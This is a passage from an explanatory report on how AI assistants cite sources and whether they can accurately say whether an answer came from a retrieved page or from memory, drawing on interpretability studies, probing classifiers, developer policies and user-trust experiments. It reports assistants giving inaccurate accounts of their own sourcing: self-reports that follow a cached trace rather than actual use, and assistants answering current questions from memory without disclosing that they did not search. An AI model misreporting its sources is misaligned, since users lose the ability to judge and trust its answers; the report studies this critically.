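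At least 15 to 20 per cent of claims had no support in any retrieved page. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them and 3.33 for those supported only by uncited pages. Amani and colleagues suggest that the unsupported claims came from memory. Some probably did, but this method can't show where any claim came from. A model may have remembered a fact that also appears in a retrieved page, and an unsupported claim may be a misreading of a page. Links can also come from memory, as up to about 5 per cent of cited addresses, depending on the product, were not among the search results.

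Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search switched off. When the models showed some knowledge of a story from before their cutoff, they gave no source 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked about 140 recent articles with search switched on. The models linked to a Canadian news site in 52 per cent of responses, but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28 per cent. The naming rate ranged from 2 per cent for Gemini to 54 per cent for ChatGPT, so someone who read Gemini's answers without opening the links would almost never learn which newsroom reported the story.

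## What an assistant can tell users about its source

A citation can show that a page supports an answer, but not that the assistant used the page. A user could ask whether the answer came from the web or from the assistant's memory, but the assistant's reply, a source report, is useful only if the model can distinguish the two.

### Asking the model

In October, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models produce these reports. In one of their examples, a model reads a one-sentence document and then names the capital of France. It answers "Paris" whether the document is about the capital of France or of Canada. When the researchers then ask for the source, the model reports the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. It could be doing this in three ways:

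- It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
- It compares the answer with its memory.
- It uses a trace that its earlier computation left behind.

The third explanation depends on how models store a conversation. As a model processes each token, it saves two lists of numbers at every layer, called a key and a value. When it processes a later token, the keys determine how much each earlier token matters, and the values supply the information. The saved lists make up the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The saved numbers also reflect the text that came before, so "Paris" leaves different numbers in the cache after a document about France than after a sentence about snow.

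The researchers tested four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on simple facts such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. They let a model answer, edited its cache, and then asked it for the source. In some edits, they changed the document but kept the saved state of the question and answer. In others, they kept the document but replaced the question-and-answer state with one from another run, in which the model had given the same answer after reading a different document.

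| Edit made after the answer | Original report | Reports that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a document with a false answer that the model had repeated | Document | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | Document | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the answer | Memory | 0% |
| Copy in the state from a run with a supporting document | Memory | 100% |
| Copy in the state from a run with an irrelevant document | Document | 100% |

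All four models gave these results. Their reports depended on the state saved while the model was answering. Rereading can't explain the results, because the models could quote the replacement document but did not change their reports. Comparing the answer with memory can't explain the last two rows, because the answer was "Paris" before and after the edit. In tests with Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97 to 100 per cent of reports followed the copied state.

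The trace is also linked to the choice of source. In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues calculated the average difference between the values saved after supporting documents and after irrelevant ones. Adding or subtracting this difference after the answer could reverse nearly every report. Doing so while the model was answering switched the source of 51 to 85 per cent of answers, even though the prompt favoured the other source.

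None of this shows that source reports are generally accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, and they used one wording of the source question. The trace may also record only that a useful document was available, not that the model used it. A model that knows the capital of France and reads a document naming Paris will report the document as its source, even though it may have answered from memory.

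A follow-up experiment partly distinguishes between a model having a document and using it. The researchers warned the two smaller models that the document might be wrong. The models then answered from memory and correctly reported doing so for at least 48 per cent of facts in one model and 78 per cent in the other, even though a relevant document was in the input. But those answers contradicted the document. When the document and memory agree, which is when post-rationalisation can occur, the experiment has no independent record of which source the model used.

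Long conversations could cause another problem if software drops old pages and reprocesses the remaining text, because this rebuilds the saved state without the document. The study kept the original state and didn't test this. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six open models could track where their knowledge came from, and concludes that scale alone is the wrong way to improve this ability. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* acknowledges that Gemini can misrepresent how it cites sources or provides fresh information.

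### A classifier for the source

Software could instead infer an answer's source from the model's hidden states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to do this for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They give the example of an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares, an error for which the airline was liable. A sign that the answer had not come from the airline's policy would have been a reason to check it.

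To train such a classifier, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Brink and colleagues got them by making only one source available at a time:

1. They took passages from Wikipedia and picked out names of people, places and other things.
2. They tested whether the model could supply each name without the passage, using three prompts.
3. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to recall it.
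4. If it couldn't, they left the name in and deleted a different one, so that the model had to read it.
5. They added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the name.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each model. The main classifier combines the hidden states from all layers and computes a weighted sum, much like the drift probe. Its macro-F1, which averages performance on the two sources and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. A classifier that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain part of the result but not most of it.

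The classifier's score fell on harder tests, to between 0.77 and 0.81 on documents that contradicted the models' memory and to 0.72 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer. In that second test, a more complex version of the classifier did little better than chance. An assistant that remembers "Berlin" and retrieves a page about Berlin's nightlife presents much the same problem as the unrelated passage. When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, the classifier attributed 87 per cent of answers to the passage, but nobody knows how many of those attributions were right.

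A "from memory" label could therefore often be wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of cited claims come from memory, which is within the range Abbas and colleagues found in small models. If the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for either source, it will flag 9.5 of every 100 claims correctly and 4.5 wrongly, so 68 per cent of its flags will be right. If it is right only 72 per cent of the time, only 22 per cent of its flags will be right.

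Brink and colleagues also compared the classifier's labels with the models' errors. When a model had the answer in memory but got an irrelevant passage, answers attributed to the passage were up to about 70 per cent more likely to be wrong than those attributed to memory. When the model didn't have the answer in memory and the passage contained it, answers attributed to memory were only about 30 per cent more likely to be wrong than those attributed to the passage. The second figure is surprisingly small, since a model answering from memory in that case should nearly always be wrong. Unless errors were already common among answers attributed to the passage, some of the labels were probably wrong, or the models had more answers in memory than the tests had detected. Many answers attributed to the appropriate source were also wrong.

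The classifier needs access to the model's hidden states, and each model needs its own version. It also doesn't explain the model's choice. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that an internal signal can predict which source a model will use without causing that choice.

### From logged facts to inferences

An assistant could make five kinds of statement about an answer, some much easier to verify than others. The table lists them from easiest to hardest.

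| Statement | What it rests on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A search took place | The software's log | Look at the log |
| The assistant opened this page, dated 12 March | The log and the date on the page | Open the page |
| The page supports the answer | A reading of the page | Read the passage |
| Memory and the page disagreed | An answer generated without the page | Ask again with search off |
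| The answer came from the page | A source report or a classifier | No direct check in ordinary use |

An assistant's statement about its source is a logged fact only if the software displays it from its records, because a model can generate the words "I searched the web" without having searched. The log also shows when the software fetched a page, but the publication date comes from the page itself and may be missing or wrong.

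The source of an answer is easiest to infer when the model's memory and the retrieved page disagree. To establish a disagreement, the software has to get the model's answer before adding any page to the input. It may need more than one answer, because an unsure model may answer "Smith" once and "Jones" the next time. If the model consistently answers "Smith" without the page and "Jones" with it, the page very probably changed the answer. When memory and the page agree, the page's date usually matters more than the source.

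### One answer in three wordings

Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2025 and names Smith as a football club's coach. In December 2026 a user asks who the coach is. A search finds an article on the club's website, dated 12 March 2026, reporting that Jones has replaced Smith. The assistant could answer in three ways:

- *With a link only:* "The coach is Jones," followed by a link to the article.
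- *With the search and the date:* "I searched today. The club's website reported on 12 March 2026 that Jones had replaced Smith."
- *With a claim about the source:* "I remembered Smith, but I took Jones from the club's website."

The first wording lets the user check that the page names Jones, but the user won't learn that the article is nine months old without opening the link. The second gives the date, the change and the publisher in the sentence itself. The user can compare these with the article, and can check the search if the product displays a record of it. The date also helps the user judge whether Jones may have left since the article appeared. If the club changes coach an average of 0.5 times a year, the constant-rate formula gives a 31 per cent chance that Jones has left since March, compared with about 1 per cent for a report from last week.

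From the third wording, the user learns more about the assistant and less about the club. The user could switch search off and ask again to see whether the model names Smith. But the user can't directly check that the assistant "took" the answer from the website, and even if it did, that wouldn't show whether Jones is still there.

When an assistant can't resolve a conflict between retrieved text and its memory, it can give both answers. Suppose a search finds only an undated page that lists Jones as coach. The assistant could answer, "The coach is probably Jones, according to an undated page. My training data, which ends in June 2025, names Smith, and I found no report of the change." The user then knows that a dated report would help settle the question.

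The assistant should say which answer is probably right, because listing two names without comment would make them look equally likely. In the coach example, the page is more likely to be right. For Juan Soto's birthplace, memory is more likely to be right, so the assistant should put Santo Domingo first and mention the conflicting page only as a likely mistake. In either case, both answers may be wrong.

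### What developers disclose

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks an assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where a reasonable user might be surprised. OpenAI also counts withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. By that standard, an assistant that answers a question about current facts from memory should say that it did not search.

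Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override this default with explicit instructions. The assistant can usually share its training cutoff and list its tools, but its hidden reasoning may be confidential, so a user may not see that the model detected a conflict. The document also discourages irrelevant notices. In one example, a user asks the assistant to rewrite an introduction, and the assistant breaks the rules by announcing that it won't use its browsing tool.

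A published rule doesn't show whether a product follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a "north star" that OpenAI is still adjusting its systems towards, and presents tests of how well models follow it.

Anthropic discloses less, since it does not publish the system prompts it uses for chats with search on. When Willison asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published prompt, Claude replied that guidelines on web search and citations arrive in separate blocks. A model's report about itself can be wrong, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic discloses.

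Gemini's Sources button gives users an indirect sign of where an answer came from. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, if a response has no Sources button, Gemini provided no links for it. The missing button doesn't tell the user whether Gemini searched. The AI Downside complains, based on user reports, that Gemini often answers questions about current matters from memory with no sign that it hasn't searched.

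Google has been clearer that a page can support an answer without being its source. An older Google help page describes a double-check button that ran a search after Gemini had answered and highlighted statements in green if the search found similar content. The help page warned that the link to that content was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

### How people respond to links and warnings

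More information helps users only if they notice it and react sensibly. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as how often adults need vaccines. The researchers kept the answers the same and randomly varied what appeared with them. The table compares each addition with a plain AI answer.

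| Addition | Trust | Clicks | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference links | Higher | More | More |
| Coloured highlighting of uncertain text | Lower | Fewer | Less |
| Explanation of how AI search works | No change on average | Fewer | No clear change |

Links raised trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or broken. The highlighting made people more sceptical, but they clicked less and spent less time on the answers. Ideally, a warning about an outdated fact should prompt people to check it.

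The experiment doesn't quite show what the study's abstract claims, that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Participants saw either low-confidence highlighting alone or a mixture of high and low, never high-confidence highlighting alone. The effects also varied by topic, with links significantly raising trust on three of the nine and highlighting significantly lowering it on five.

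*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised trust even when they were chosen at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check.

Few people check an assistant's references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22 per cent of them and clicked on about 12 per cent. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but these students had been asked to judge accuracy, so ordinary users may check even less.

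In experiments cited in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), people relied more on a model's answers when it sounded more confident, and reliable expressions of uncertainty improved their accuracy. But *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence.

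None of these experiments varied the date given with an answer, so they don't show whether a date such as "reported on 12 March 2026" would lead more people to check the answer, or would seem a sign of care and lead them to trust it more.

### The case for saying less

Detailed information about sources can make an assistant harder to use without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in research papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. To compare it with ordinary source links, 26 NASA researchers and engineers used both versions while editing AI-written drafts.

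| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The detail lowered trust, but participants kept about as much of the AI's text as before. The researchers suggest that learning a cluttered interface in limited time left people with little attention for editing. Similarity is a crude measure, because correcting one wrong number can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. The study excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed it, mostly for reasons such as rushing or entering gibberish.

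Other research offers more support for showing sources. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Users can check an answer against its source, whereas an explanation may only make the answer sound more convincing.

Users may also ignore what an assistant discloses. Only a minority will see information that requires a click, and few people would read a complete list of the dozens of pages an assistant may retrieve for one prompt.

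A more serious objection is that a true disclosure can make an answer look safer than it is. In Kale's test on changed facts, GPT-5 was wrong in nearly one in four of the cases where it searched, even though it could have truthfully told users "I searched the web." A label such as "source: web page" can mislead in the same way and is also harder to verify.

These objections apply much less to a date in the sentence itself. "Jones replaced Smith in March, according to the club's website" is only a few words longer than "The coach is Jones", and users can see that the information could be out of date without opening anything. The full list of pages can stay behind a button.
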